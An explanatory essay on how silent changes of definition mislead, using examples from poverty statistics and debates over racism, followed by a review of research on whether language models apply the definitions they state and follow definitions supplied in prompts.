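Two claims can use the same measure but describe different populations. The official poverty rate fell in 2025 for children, from 14.3 to 13.4 percent, but the Congressional Research Service reports no decline for people aged 65 and over. "Poverty fell" and "poverty didn't fall" are both true, of different age groups. The official measure and the Supplemental Poverty Measure (SPM) also don't cover exactly the same children, because the official measure leaves out those under 15 who live with no relatives, such as some foster children. For direct comparisons, the Census Bureau uses an adjusted series, "official+", that includes them.

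Child poverty under the Supplemental Poverty Measure fell by 46 percent between 2020 and 2021, then more than doubled by 2022. A critic and a supporter of the government could each accurately quote the change for a different period and appear to disagree about the facts.

If two conflicting claims use the same measure, period and place, the disagreement is real. For example, a claim that SPM child poverty fell across the United States between 2021 and 2022 contradicts the Census Bureau's figures, and pointing out that definitions of poverty vary doesn't resolve the contradiction.

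Even when a writer states a definition, it also has to suit the question. A user who wants to know whether ending the expanded child tax credit made children poorer needs a measure that includes tax credits. "The official rate hardly changed" is true, but it would mislead that user because the official rate doesn't count tax credits. The National Academies' *Pathways to Reduce Child Poverty* (2026) found that the Supplemental Poverty Measure (SPM) had several advantages for studying federal tax credits. The official measure has an advantage for comparisons with the 1960s because its figures begin in 1959, while the Census Bureau's SPM series begins in 2009.

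### "Racism" as prejudice and as a system

Poverty figures come from agencies that publish their methods, but people often disagree about what "racism" means, and many have a political stake in the outcome.

Some people use "racism" to mean personal prejudice, such as contempt for people because of their race or a belief that their race is inferior. They say this reserves a grave accusation for something a person can be blamed for and can stop doing. They also point out that a gap between racial groups can have many causes, so the gap alone doesn't show that anyone has done wrong. Others use the word to mean a system of laws, institutions and customs that produces worse outcomes for some racial groups, whether or not the people running it are prejudiced. They say rules can keep doing harm long after the attitudes behind them have faded, and that a word confined to attitudes draws attention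 away from that harm. People can agree that both exist and still disagree about which to call racism.

A hypothetical bank lends only to people with a large deposit. In its town, fewer Black applicants than white applicants have one, because their families have less wealth. The staff apply the rule to everyone and bear no ill will towards anybody. The bank's lending is racist under the second definition but not under the first. Two people may therefore agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the lending is racist.

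Each definition can feed a bad argument. One that suits the political left goes like this:

- The bank's lending is racist, because its deposit rule puts Black applicants at a disadvantage.
- Racism is contempt for people of another race.
- Therefore, the people who run the bank hold Black people in contempt.

An argument that suits the political right runs the other way:

- The people who run the bank hold nobody in contempt, so its lending isn't racist.
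- Lending that isn't racist doesn't put Black applicants at a disadvantage.
- Therefore, the deposit rule doesn't put Black applicants at a disadvantage.

Both conclusions are false of this bank. The first argument goes from a system that disadvantages Black applicants to prejudiced attitudes, and the second goes from a lack of prejudice to the conclusion that the system doesn't disadvantage them. Both depend on the premise that a bank disadvantages Black applicants only if the people who run it are prejudiced. The deposit rule is a counterexample because it disadvantages Black applicants even though the people who run this bank aren't prejudiced.

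Writing out the definitions doesn't settle whether the bank should change its rule. A lender may have good reasons to ask for deposits, and there may be ways to protect its money that exclude fewer people. The decision depends on costs, fairness and alternatives, which the two sides can discuss without first agreeing on what to call the rule. If an AI silently picks one definition and answers that the bank "is" or "is not" racist, it classifies the bank without addressing whether the rule should change.

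### Retreating to a modest claim

The bank arguments change the meaning between one premise and the next. In conversation, the change often comes only after someone objects. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this pattern in 2005, in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, after the medieval motte-and-bailey castle. People wanted to live in the bailey, an enclosed yard, but it was hard to defend. The motte, a mound with a tower on it, was easy to defend but unpleasant to live in. People withdrew to the motte when attackers came and returned to the bailey after the attackers left.

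In a motte-and-bailey argument, the bailey is the bold claim a speaker wants to make, and the motte is a modest one that is easier to defend. An activist might say that the bank's managers are racists who should lose their jobs. When challenged to show that the managers despise anyone, the activist replies that "racist" refers only to the unequal effects of the deposit rule. When the challenger gives up, the activist calls for dismissals again. A defender of the bank can do the same by saying that racism in lending has ended. When confronted with the deposit rule, the defender explains that this meant only that bankers no longer despise Black customers, and later argues that nobody needs to examine lending rules any more.

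In both cases the modest claim may be true, but a successful defence of it misleads the audience by appearing to defend the bold claim too. A speaker who says "I went too far, and I'm now claiming only this" also retreats, but does so openly, so the audience knows that the speaker has dropped the bold claim.

Sometimes a speaker meant the modest claim from the start and was misunderstood. The conclusion they drew from the claim is better evidence of what they meant than their later explanation. For example, unequal effects might justify changing a rule, but they don't by themselves justify dismissing managers for prejudice. If the earlier conclusion requires the bold reading, the speaker was relying on that reading and should either defend it or withdraw the conclusion.

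The same check works on a chatbot's answers. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that child poverty reached a record low in 2025, so poor families have never had more help. The user objects that the SPM rate was far lower in 2021, and the chatbot replies that it meant the official measure. The first half of its answer is true by that measure. But the official measure leaves out tax credits and food aid, so it can't support the second half, and the chatbot should withdraw that claim.

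### When the hearer supplies the ordinary meaning

A speaker can mislead while making a single claim and keeping the same definition throughout. According to Macagno (2011), equivocation deceives because the speaker and hearer understand a word differently. The speaker redefines the word in order to apply it to something, and the hearer draws a conclusion from the word's ordinary meaning.

Macagno builds on the work of Hamblin, the logician whose example about legal and moral obligation appeared in the previous section. We can't directly observe what a speaker means by a word. According to Macagno, we infer it implicitly, starting from the presumption that the word has its ordinary meaning, and we keep that presumption until there is evidence against it. This is usually sensible, since conversation would be very slow if we had to ask for a definition of every word, but it lets a speaker exploit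 a private definition that the hearer has no reason to suspect.

"Child poverty reached a record low in 2025" can mislead in this way even if the writer uses the official definition throughout. Most readers don't know that the official measure ignores taxes and food aid. They will probably take "poverty" to mean not having enough to live on, and conclude that fewer children than ever lack enough. The SPM, which counts resources in a way that is closer to that everyday meaning, doesn't support this conclusion.

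This is harder to detect than a motte-and-bailey because the text contains no inconsistency. The writer can prevent the error by correcting the reader's assumption before the reader relies on it. A short clause is enough, as in "By the official measure, which leaves out tax credits and food aid". "By the official measure" alone is enough for an economist, but it may reassure other readers that their assumption is right, since "official" sounds like "correct". How much a writer needs to explain depends on what the likely reader will infer, and an AI system with many kinds of users often has little information about that.

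### Shifts that nobody intends

The castle and the private definition both suggest a speaker who is trying to get away with something. Accusing someone of bad faith requires evidence of that intent, but a silent change of definition can be a fault even when it is unintentional. The invented answer about the tax credit is just as false if the system found one figure on each of two web pages, both headed "child poverty rate", and combined them without noticing that the definitions differed.

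An unannounced change of definition is a fault if the answer's conclusion depends on treating two senses of a word as one, as with the false trend. It is also a fault if a reasonable reader, assuming that a word keeps its ordinary or previously stated meaning, would come to believe something the evidence doesn't support. Both conditions apply regardless of what the writer intended. If all the definitions used classify a case the same way, as the protest codebooks do with a large peaceful march, an unannounced change does little harm.

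Intention still matters for how we fix the fault. A person who retreats to a modest claim on purpose knows both claims and can give up the tactic. A system that merges figures from different sources needs a way to keep each figure attached to its definition, and asking it to be more honest won't provide one. It is also easy to read intention into a model's answers where there may be none. The sense a model gives an undefined word can vary with the nearby text, so it could make a bold claim about racism in one sense and defend a modest one in the other without any plan to deceive, and the result would look exactly like a motte-and-bailey. Whether or not the shift was deliberate, the user can ask for a statement of which definition the original claim used and a withdrawal of whatever doesn't follow under that definition.

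## When a model states one definition and applies another

A user who suspects a silent switch can ask the model for its definition. This stated definition may differ from the applied definition, the one that would explain how the model sorts cases. To find out how often the two differ, researchers compare what a model writes about a concept with what it does with examples.

### Inferring a definition from examples

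Suppose a model defines a protest as a peaceful public gathering of three or more people. It then classifies a lone man with a placard, a crowd that turns violent and the hospital walkout as protests. These classifications all conflict with its stated definition but fit CAMEO's, so the model is more likely to be applying CAMEO's. Asking about a large peaceful march wouldn't have helped, because the march is a protest under both definitions.

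An experimenter can also ask the model to write an example of a protest, or to edit a description so that it starts or stops describing one. The experimenter then asks the model in a new conversation whether the example it wrote is a protest. This check works even when nobody agrees on the right definition. If the model answers that its own example is not a protest, it has either changed its standard or made a mistake.

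### The Potemkin study

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) used all of these tasks. The title refers to Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

According to the paper, a few exam questions can show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get haikus wrong in the same way every time. The paper defines an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels each text as fitting the concept (1) or not (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A keystone set is a minimal set of questions that people can answer correctly only if their interpretation is *f*\*. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its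 interpretation isn't *f*\*, so an exam that works for people would give a misleading result for the model.

The researchers used a correct definition as their basic test of understanding. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as the haiku, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. They tested Claude-3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama-3.3, Qwen2-VL, Gemini-2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers graded the models' definitions themselves and judged 94.2 percent of them correct.

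The models did much worse at using the concepts they had defined correctly. For classification, they judged whether examples fit a concept, using literary examples, games that economics PhD students had written, and Reddit posts that psychologists had labelled for biases. For generation, they wrote examples under constraints, such as a set theme or a required word. For editing, they changed an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, for instance by filling a gap in a haiku.

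In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When it is asked to write text in that scheme, it supplies words that don't rhyme. The researchers then ask whether the words rhyme, and it correctly answers that they don't.

Mancoridis and colleagues measured what they call incoherence to find out whether models have a slightly wrong but consistent version of a concept or several conflicting ones. They added the reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini, and had each of the nine models write five instances and five non-instances of every concept, for a total of 2,880 texts. In separate queries, each model then classified its own texts as instances or non-instances. The incoherence score is twice the share of texts that a model classified differently from what it had been asked to write, so 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means no better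 than guessing. GPT-4o scored 0.64, a mismatch on 32 percent of its texts, while o3-mini scored 0.03.

Another test started with general-knowledge benchmark questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote new questions about the same concept, answered them, introduced a subtle error into some answers, and then graded the results. The researchers present the rate of wrong grades as a lower bound on potemkin understanding because it leaves out cases where a model approves its own bad answer.

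| Test | Reported score | Share of answers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Generating examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Judging its own examples (incoherence) | 0.22 | 11% |
| Grading its own answers | 0.62 | 31% |

The last two tests rank the models very differently. Claude-3.5 had the second-worst incoherence score but the best score for grading its own answers, while o3-mini had the best incoherence score and one of the worse grading scores. The two tests therefore can't both be measuring a single quality called understanding. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself on only 2 percent of its own examples but misclassified about 24 percent of examples it hadn't written, so self-contradiction explains few of its errors.

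### Objections to the scores

The scores in the table look worse than the failure rates because the researchers doubled the score on every test where guessing would be right half the time. They say so openly, and the doubling means that guessing would score 1 on each of these tests. But a reader who sees a "potemkin rate" of 0.55 will probably think that models got more than half the questions wrong. The researchers didn't double the generation and editing scores, so those need no correction.

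A deeper objection is that people are also better at defining concepts than at applying them. A student can memorise the definition of the sunk cost fallacy and still not recognise it in a friend's decision to keep repairing an old car. The study assumes that a person who defines a concept correctly can use it, but it didn't test people on the same tasks, so it can't show that the gap is larger in models than in people.

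Mancoridis and colleagues answer the complaint that a single definition is too easy a test. They simulated stricter keystones, in which a model had to define a concept and also classify several examples correctly, and found only modest improvement on ten further examples. They also printed errors that, in their judgement, nobody who understood the concept would make. Neither the simulation nor these selected errors provide the missing human failure rate.

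Some of the failures may also have little to do with the concepts. Claude-3.5's examples of psychological biases all met the psychologists' standards, yet its verdicts on the Reddit posts disagreed with the labels about 31 percent of the time. A model without the concepts would be unlikely to write such good examples, and some of the posts may have been borderline. In game theory, Gemini-2.0 failed every generation task. Those tasks could require a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (ones where nobody can gain without someone else losing) and no repeated numbers. Someone who knows what "Pareto-optimal" means can still get that table wrong.

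### Do newer models agree with themselves?

The models in the Potemkin study are several generations old. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran a similar test on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 491 concepts that the models had identified in benchmark questions. Each model wrote a valid and an invalid example of a concept, then judged whether each example was valid.

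Their scale runs in the opposite direction from the older incoherence scale, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The models averaged 0.89 on valid examples and 0.67 on invalid ones, which correspond to 0.11 and 0.33 on the older scale. The average of those two is 0.22, the same as the overall score from 2025.

That coincidence doesn't prove that models haven't improved, because the concepts and prompts changed. Both studies tested GPT-4o. It had the worst incoherence score in 2025 but came close to perfect agreement on several of the 2026 tests involving examples and their attributes, so the result evidently depends heavily on how researchers set the task. Models also differ widely. GPT-5 scored 0.96 on valid examples and 0.91 on invalid ones, while Mistral Large scored 0.64 and −0.44, which means that it classified only 28 percent of its invalid examples as invalid.

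Answering "yes" to both questions counted as consistent, so a model with a habit of saying yes would look more consistent than it is. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this habit from consistent use of concepts. They also found that self-consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. The more consistent models reproduced more of a set of physician-confirmed clinical mistakes, although within any one model, consistency on a concept didn't predict where it would make those mistakes.

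### Repairing a definition with counterexamples

A counterexample is a case that a definition classifies wrongly. Philosophers use counterexamples to bring a stated definition closer to the concept people apply. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) tested whether language models can do the same.

They chose 20 everyday concepts, 10 nouns and 10 verbs, and Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple definition of each. The definition of a friend, for example, was "A person you like who also likes you". One copy of a model proposed a counterexample, another revised the definition to deal with it, and the cycle repeated. In some chains, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. In others, Claude Opus 4.5 played both roles for 10 rounds.

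Over the 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. As judged by Opus 4.5, accuracy rose modestly in the first two rounds and then levelled off, and the share of valid counterexamples fell from 48 percent to 9 percent. Most of the later repairs therefore addressed faults that didn't exist, often by adding another special case. Showing the models all the earlier rounds made little difference.

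Five people with training in philosophy or linguistics, including both researchers, assessed 60 counterexamples from Opus's early rounds. They accepted 32 percent on average, while Opus accepted 60 percent. One counterexample to a definition of "game" described children's make-believe without fixed rules. Four of the five raters denied that this was a game, but Opus accepted it, appealing to psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage. Opus seems more likely to have been generally ready to accept objections than to have had a broader concept of "game", which would explain that verdict but not the pattern across all the concepts. Opus was the one to accept the counterexample in 96 of its 108 disagreements with individual raters.

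However, the human raters' agreement with one another was only slight to fair (0.10 to 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so they are not a firm standard. Opus agreed with their majority verdict at 0.42. No people played the game, so we don't know whether philosophers would have improved their definitions over the same number of rounds.

Some definitions also went back and forth. In the Opus chains, the requirement that an expert understand principles, not just have knowledge, appeared and disappeared about four times per chain. By contrast, almost every chain kept the requirement that forgiving someone means giving up resentment. This is evidence that the stated definition of "expert" is unstable when someone keeps demanding revisions. It is weaker evidence about the definition the model applies, since Drucker and Mahowald tracked the wording and didn't have the model sort the same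 people into experts and non-experts after each round.

Vague wording can also hide a mismatch. One definition required a neighbour to live in "close proximity", and a counterexample described a rural family whose nearest neighbour was two miles away. The human raters and Opus rejected the counterexample because two miles can be close in the country. A definition this vague is hard to contradict, so an experiment on applied definitions needs a stated definition that clearly includes or excludes the test cases.

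### Three causes of a mismatch

Researchers can observe a mismatch between a model's stated definition and its use of a term without knowing the cause. The model's concept may be unstable, so that it applies different standards in different tasks. The concept may be stable, but the model may apply it incorrectly, for example by miscounting syllables. Or the stated definition may not describe the model's concept accurately, as when someone defines a chair as a seat with four legs but calls a three-legged one a chair.

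The ABAB example looks most like an execution error. GPT-4o's definition and its verdict on the rhyme agree, and only the writing went wrong. An incoherence test would still count it as a contradiction, because the model rejected an example it had produced as valid. A high incoherence score can therefore come from either an unstable concept or poor execution. A low score doesn't show that the stated definition is right, since a model that consistently applies a different definition will accept all its own examples.

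Psychologists and linguists face the same problem when they separate competence, the underlying capacity, from performance on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a child who fails a test of understanding false beliefs because she doesn't understand the wording of the question. Likewise, a model may fail because of the required answer format.

Researchers can look for hidden competence by giving the model help. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a Llama model recognised characters' mental states 99.4 percent of the time but answered only 27.5 percent of questions correctly when it had to apply that knowledge. Help in the prompt, such as worked examples, closed part of the gap. This suggests that the model already had some of the competence, though worked examples can also teach a model something it lacked.

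*KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, supplies the knowledge that a question requires. On questions where that knowledge was moderately hard to apply, supplying it raised accuracy to between 83 and 100 percent for all but one model. Where it was hardest to apply, accuracy ranged from 63 to 94 percent. Missing knowledge is unlikely to have caused the remaining errors. Following a definition supplied in a prompt is a separate problem, because the definition may conflict with the meaning the model uses by default.

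*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) compares stated and applied rules more exactly. It adapts the Potemkin tasks to puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. In separate conversations, models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the rule as a program, judged whether new pairs of grids followed it, and made up pairs of their own. The researchers could then run each model's program and compare the output with that model's other answers.

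The paper's counts for 400 public puzzles imply that even after writing a program that worked on the known examples, the five models misjudged about 7 percent of pairs and failed about 16 percent of the time when making up their own pairs. GPT-5.4 misjudged about 3 percent and MiniMax M2.5 about 17 percent. The paper emphasises that correct programs agreed with 99.1 percent of the model's right answers in the other tasks but only 21.1 percent of its wrong ones. That contrast is less informative than it looks, because a correct program will seldom agree with a wrong answer.

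Several of these failures would have appeared without any change of task. In two identical runs, GPT-5.4 passed every test on 185 and 188 puzzles, but only 146 puzzles were in both sets. Beger and colleagues also retested it on 20 puzzles it had already passed. Five different tasks exposed a failure 25.5 percent of the time, compared with 20.2 percent for one task repeated five times. Most of the failures therefore look like variation between repeated answers, with a smaller share due to switching tasks. Difficulty applying the rule probably matters too. Without a budget for written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 78.9 to 58.0 percent at making up pairs. It also fell from 66.8 to 48.0 percent at writing the program, so the reasoning helped the model find the rule as well as apply it.

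A model's approval of its own definition is weak evidence that the definition is sound, and even weaker evidence that the model applies it. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) gave models definitions from an international standard, some intact and others with a phrase removed or a key word replaced. Most models rejected the falsified definitions but also rejected many correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 instead often identified a problem in a falsified definition but accepted it anyway.

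The causes do predict different results if an experimenter combines several tests:

| Test | Unstable concept | Execution error | Poor stated definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the word, then classify cases | Mismatch | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| Judge its own examples | Contradictions | Contradictions, mainly on hard examples | Few contradictions |
| Classify an easy case in several kinds of task | Verdict varies | Verdict stays the same | Verdict stays the same |
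| Check each condition of the definition separately | Conditions right, verdict varies | Some conditions wrong | Conditions right, verdict steadily conflicts with the definition |

Checking the conditions separately is the most useful of these for a contested term. Say a model defines a protest as a public gathering of three or more people, then calls the hospital walkout a protest. The experimenter can ask how many staff took part and whether they gathered in public. If the model wrongly answers that they gathered outside the hospital, it has misread the case, which is an execution error. If it correctly answers that they stayed at home and still calls the walkout a protest every time, its stated definition is not the one it applies. If it gives the right facts but its verdict changes from one task to another, its concept of a protest is unstable.

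## When the model's default meaning overrides or replaces a definition

The definitions in the previous section came from the models themselves. Often someone else supplies the definition, as when a researcher pastes a codebook into the prompt or a contract defines a term on its first page. But a model also has a default meaning for most words, which it uses when the prompt doesn't define them. This default can still influence the answer after the model has read the supplied definition, and it can replace the definition if the model never receives it.

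### Swapping one definition for another

If a model ignored the definition in its prompt, replacing it with a rival definition would not change the model's answers. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on this idea in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*. They took four or five definitions of each of six contested terms from published codebooks and studies. Three models then labelled the same texts under each definition, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. The models could label a text "include", "exclude" or, if it lacked a fact the definition required, "indeterminate".

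Some labels change whenever the wording of a prompt changes, even if the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore also reworded seven of the definitions without altering their rules. For one model, let *y*(*u*, *d*) be the label it gives text *u* under prompt *d*. The disagreement rate between two prompts is

δ(*d*, *d*′) = (number of texts where *y*(*u*, *d*) ≠ *y*(*u*, *d*′)) ÷ (number of texts labelled under both prompts)

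Definition sensitivity is the average δ over all pairs of rival definitions of a term. The paraphrase floor is the average δ over pairs of wordings of the same definition. The table gives both as percentages, with sensitivity before the slash and the floor after it.

| Term | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5 / 5.6 | 44.1 / 8.7 | 47.1 / 12.0 |
| Assassination | 53.7 / 11.7 | 40.3 / 15.2 | 48.6 / 12.1 |
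| Terrorism | 41.1 / 13.8 | 22.1 / 10.9 | 38.8 / 13.9 |
| Hate speech | 3.4 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 2.2 | 2.9 / 1.4 |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9 / 7.6 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 21.0 / 11.8 |
| Fake news | 17.2 / 9.7 | 14.3 / 4.9 | 61.0 / 22.2 |

Sensitivity was higher than the floor in every case, so the definitions did affect the labels. Most of the changes went in the right direction. When the researchers replaced the Crowd Counting Consortium's 2021 definition of a protest with its 2024 one, which no longer covers labour strikes, Gemma moved 264 texts from "include" to "exclude" and only 10 the other way. One of the texts described dozens of nurses picketing a hospital at the start of a strike. All three models counted it as a protest under the 2021 definition and rejected it under the 2024 one, citing its exclusion of workers' pickets.

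The choice of definition greatly changed the totals. Gemma counted 68.6 percent of 3,249 texts as protests under the Crowd Counting Consortium's 2021 definition, but 9.1 percent under the definition from the Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive, another event dataset. The share of news reports in which a model finds protests therefore means little without the definition it used.

A definition can influence a model's labels without fully controlling them. One definition of assassination, based on the Global Terrorism Database, includes failed attempts, while a stricter version requires the target to die. Every text that fits the stricter version must also fit the broader one. Yet when the models used the broader version, they left out 4.5 to 9.6 percent of these texts. Misunderstanding the definitions probably wasn't the main cause, since Gemma and Qwen correctly answered at least 94 percent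 of questions about what the definitions required. Chance may explain some of Sonnet's omissions, since it changed about 12 percent of a small sample of assassination labels when given the same prompt again.

The rows of the table aren't directly comparable. Mamaev and colleagues deliberately included borderline cases among the protest and assassination texts, and reused the assassination texts for terrorism, but drew the texts for the other terms at random. They suggest that when sensitivity is close to the floor, the model is probably relying on its default meaning. For hate speech, another possible explanation is that the definitions disagreed on few of the texts, since no model labelled more than 3.3 percent of them as hate speech under any definition.

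Sonnet's 61.0 percent for fake news has a different explanation. The model received the texts in batches of up to 50 and often gave a whole batch the same label. The texts were single-sentence claims without the facts about a news outlet that some definitions require, and Sonnet marked nearly all of them "exclude" under one definition and "indeterminate" under another. When the researchers repeated one batch with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed. The figure therefore mainly reflects twelve decisions about whole batches, not 600 separate decisions about texts.

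### When a category's name conflicts with its definition

The rival definitions of protest all describe something people might well call a protest. A harder test attaches a definition to a name that doesn't fit it. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) did this with a codebook for news reports of political violence in Pakistan. They swapped the category names, so that a model might have to answer "riot" for a report that met the definition of an assassination. In a separate test, they replaced the names with uninformative ones such as "LABEL_1". Mistral-7B and Llama-8B became less accurate in both tests, even though the definitions hadn't changed.

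They also added a rule that a category didn't apply to any document that discussed an elephant, and inserted the sentence "And we also support elephants" into documents. A model passed only if it rejected the category when both the rule and the sentence were present, and gave the right label when either or both were missing. Both models did poorly. When the researchers removed parts of the codebook one by one, Mistral-7B did better with the category names alone than with definitions included. In a codebook for party manifestos, it suggested the welfare category for a sentence about education funding, although the definition excluded education.

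These were small models, and newer ones do better on some tests. But category names still cause problems. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) tested open models on political events, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Mamaev and colleagues report that adding explanations and rules to the category names raised one version of F1 from 0.457 to 0.633. When they shuffled the names among the definitions, every method scored below 0.20 on another version of F1.

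A model can score low because it kept to the names' usual meanings or because it was confused. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, separated these explanations. They reassigned the definitions in three codebooks ten times and gave each version to Mistral-7B with 1,000 documents.

| Codebook | Followed the reassigned definition | Kept the original category | Neither |
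|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 11% | 56% | 33% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 13% | 21% | 66% |
| Party manifestos | 3% | 30% | 67% |

In all three codebooks, more answers fit the original category than the new definition. But in two of them, about two-thirds of the answers fit neither, so the reassignment often seems to have confused the model rather than made it revert to its default meaning.

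Mishra and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B further on documents that people had labelled under the original codebooks. This made the models more accurate in ordinary use, but with reassigned definitions they kept the original category 5 to 29 percentage points more often. Only one of the six combinations of model and codebook clearly improved at following the definitions. A model can therefore score better because it has learned the habits of earlier coders, which doesn't help if the researcher then changes the definition. Labelled examples in the prompt also had a strong effect, and when the researchers relabelled them to match the reassigned definitions, the models followed those definitions much more often.

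These results look much worse than those of Mamaev and colleagues, possibly in part because Mamaev and colleagues used newer models and kept each term's name while changing which cases it covered. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether a model accepts a new pairing of names and definitions, not whether it accepts a new boundary. A user who supplies an unusual definition of "protest" is changing the boundary, so the results on rival definitions are more relevant. None of these experiments ran both tests on the same models, so we don't know how much each difference matters.

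### Errors that a definition doesn't correct

Another way to look for a default meaning is to let the model answer without a definition, then check whether adding one corrects its mistakes. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, did this with nine models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. Their five main datasets all concern toxic language but define it differently. One covers disruptive behaviour in online games, while others require an attack on a group.

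Adding the dataset's own definition to the prompt raised average accuracy only from 80.3 to 82.0 percent. Across all the prompt changes tested, including definitions, examples and automatic refinement, 34.8 percent of the original errors disappeared. Of the errors a model had made with more than 90 percent stated confidence, only 20.8 percent disappeared.

The researchers also asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then used software to measure how close in meaning the explanation was to each dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to be more accurate on that dataset. The correlation was moderate (0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets) and doesn't prove that the default meaning caused the errors.

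Wrong definitions had a clearer effect. With a narrow definition of hate speech from another dataset, the share of messages the models flagged was 7 to 12 percentage points too low. With a broad definition of gaming toxicity, it was 13 points too high. So the models were responding to the definitions, even though the right ones barely improved their accuracy.

One explanation is that a definition can help only where it differs from the model's default meaning and the human labels follow it. But one of the imported definitions gave slightly higher accuracy than the datasets' own definitions, which suggests that the people who labelled the messages did not always follow the written definitions.

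Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, found direct evidence of this in the codebook on political violence in Pakistan. Human coders had put nearly identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses into different categories. The written rules can also be incomplete. With another codebook, on how politicians claim credit for European Council decisions, trained coders had an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect. Independent coders who worked from the published text scored only about 0.43. The trained coders had probably developed unwritten conventions, which a model that sees only the text can't follow either.

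Some errors that seem to come from a model's default meaning are actually caused by an incomplete definition. Tai and Li clarified two categories in the Pakistan codebook, "Other" and "Assassination". Under the original rules, a body found with bullet wounds could count as an assassination even without evidence that the killer had targeted the victim. The revision raised the F1 score for "Other" on new documents from 0.429 to 0.535.

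### Redefining a familiar word

In all of these experiments the model chose a label from a list, but an AI answer is usually free text, where a word's meaning shows in how the model uses it. Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, tested something closer to free text with a translation task. They gave nine models new meanings for 150 Mandarin nouns from everyday categories such as animals, fruits and occupations. For instance, they told a model that the word for "programmer" means "apple", then asked it to translate a sentence containing the word into English.

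The models used the new meaning in 75 percent of translations. The rate was lower for frequent words (71 percent) than for rare ones (79 percent), as we would expect if a familiar meaning competes with the one in the prompt. Context had a larger effect, with a rate of 86 percent when the rest of the sentence suited the new meaning and 64 percent when it suited the old one. A model given a special definition of "protest" may therefore be more likely to revert to the ordinary meaning when a sentence strongly suggests it, although nobody tested contested terms this way.

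The models in the experiment also made the opposite error. When the prompt told them to rely on their knowledge of Mandarin and ignore any new rule, they still used the new meaning 60 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 29 percent of the time when it answered without reasoning first, and never when it reasoned. But two Qwen models used the new meaning almost every time when they reasoned, even when told to ignore it. In answers that draw on several sources, a definition from one source might therefore affect how the model understands a claim from another.

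A word's familiar meaning can also influence a model in ways that don't show in its final answer. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) adapted the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. One prompt defined "doctor" as "forest" and asked for a word related to "doctor". A comparison prompt gave the same definition to a word with little meaning of its own. Wu and colleagues report that familiar associations, such as "hospital" for "doctor", still affected the probabilities the models gave to possible answers.

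### When the definition is missing

A contract in one experiment defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in its Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. If a company uses a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list, the contract doesn't require the distributor to report it, but a reader who sees only the reporting clause would probably think it does.

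Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, studied how models answer such questions with and without the definition. They first checked whether models could follow a given definition, using 1,244 human-written questions about redefined words. GPT-6-astra used the stated meaning on 99.8 percent of them, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0 percent. For the two GPT models, then, the default meaning rarely overrides a clear definition in a simple question.

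For their main test, Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. The terms included common words with new meanings, made-up words, and common words with their usual meanings. The models read a passage that used a term and chose among four answers to a question about it. Without the definitions, they had the following error rates.

| Type of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
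|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Made-up word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Both models did worse on familiar words with new meanings than on made-up words, which suggests that already having a wrong meaning for a word causes more errors than not knowing the word at all. A model has to work out the meaning of a made-up word from the passage, but it has no obvious reason to do so for a familiar one.

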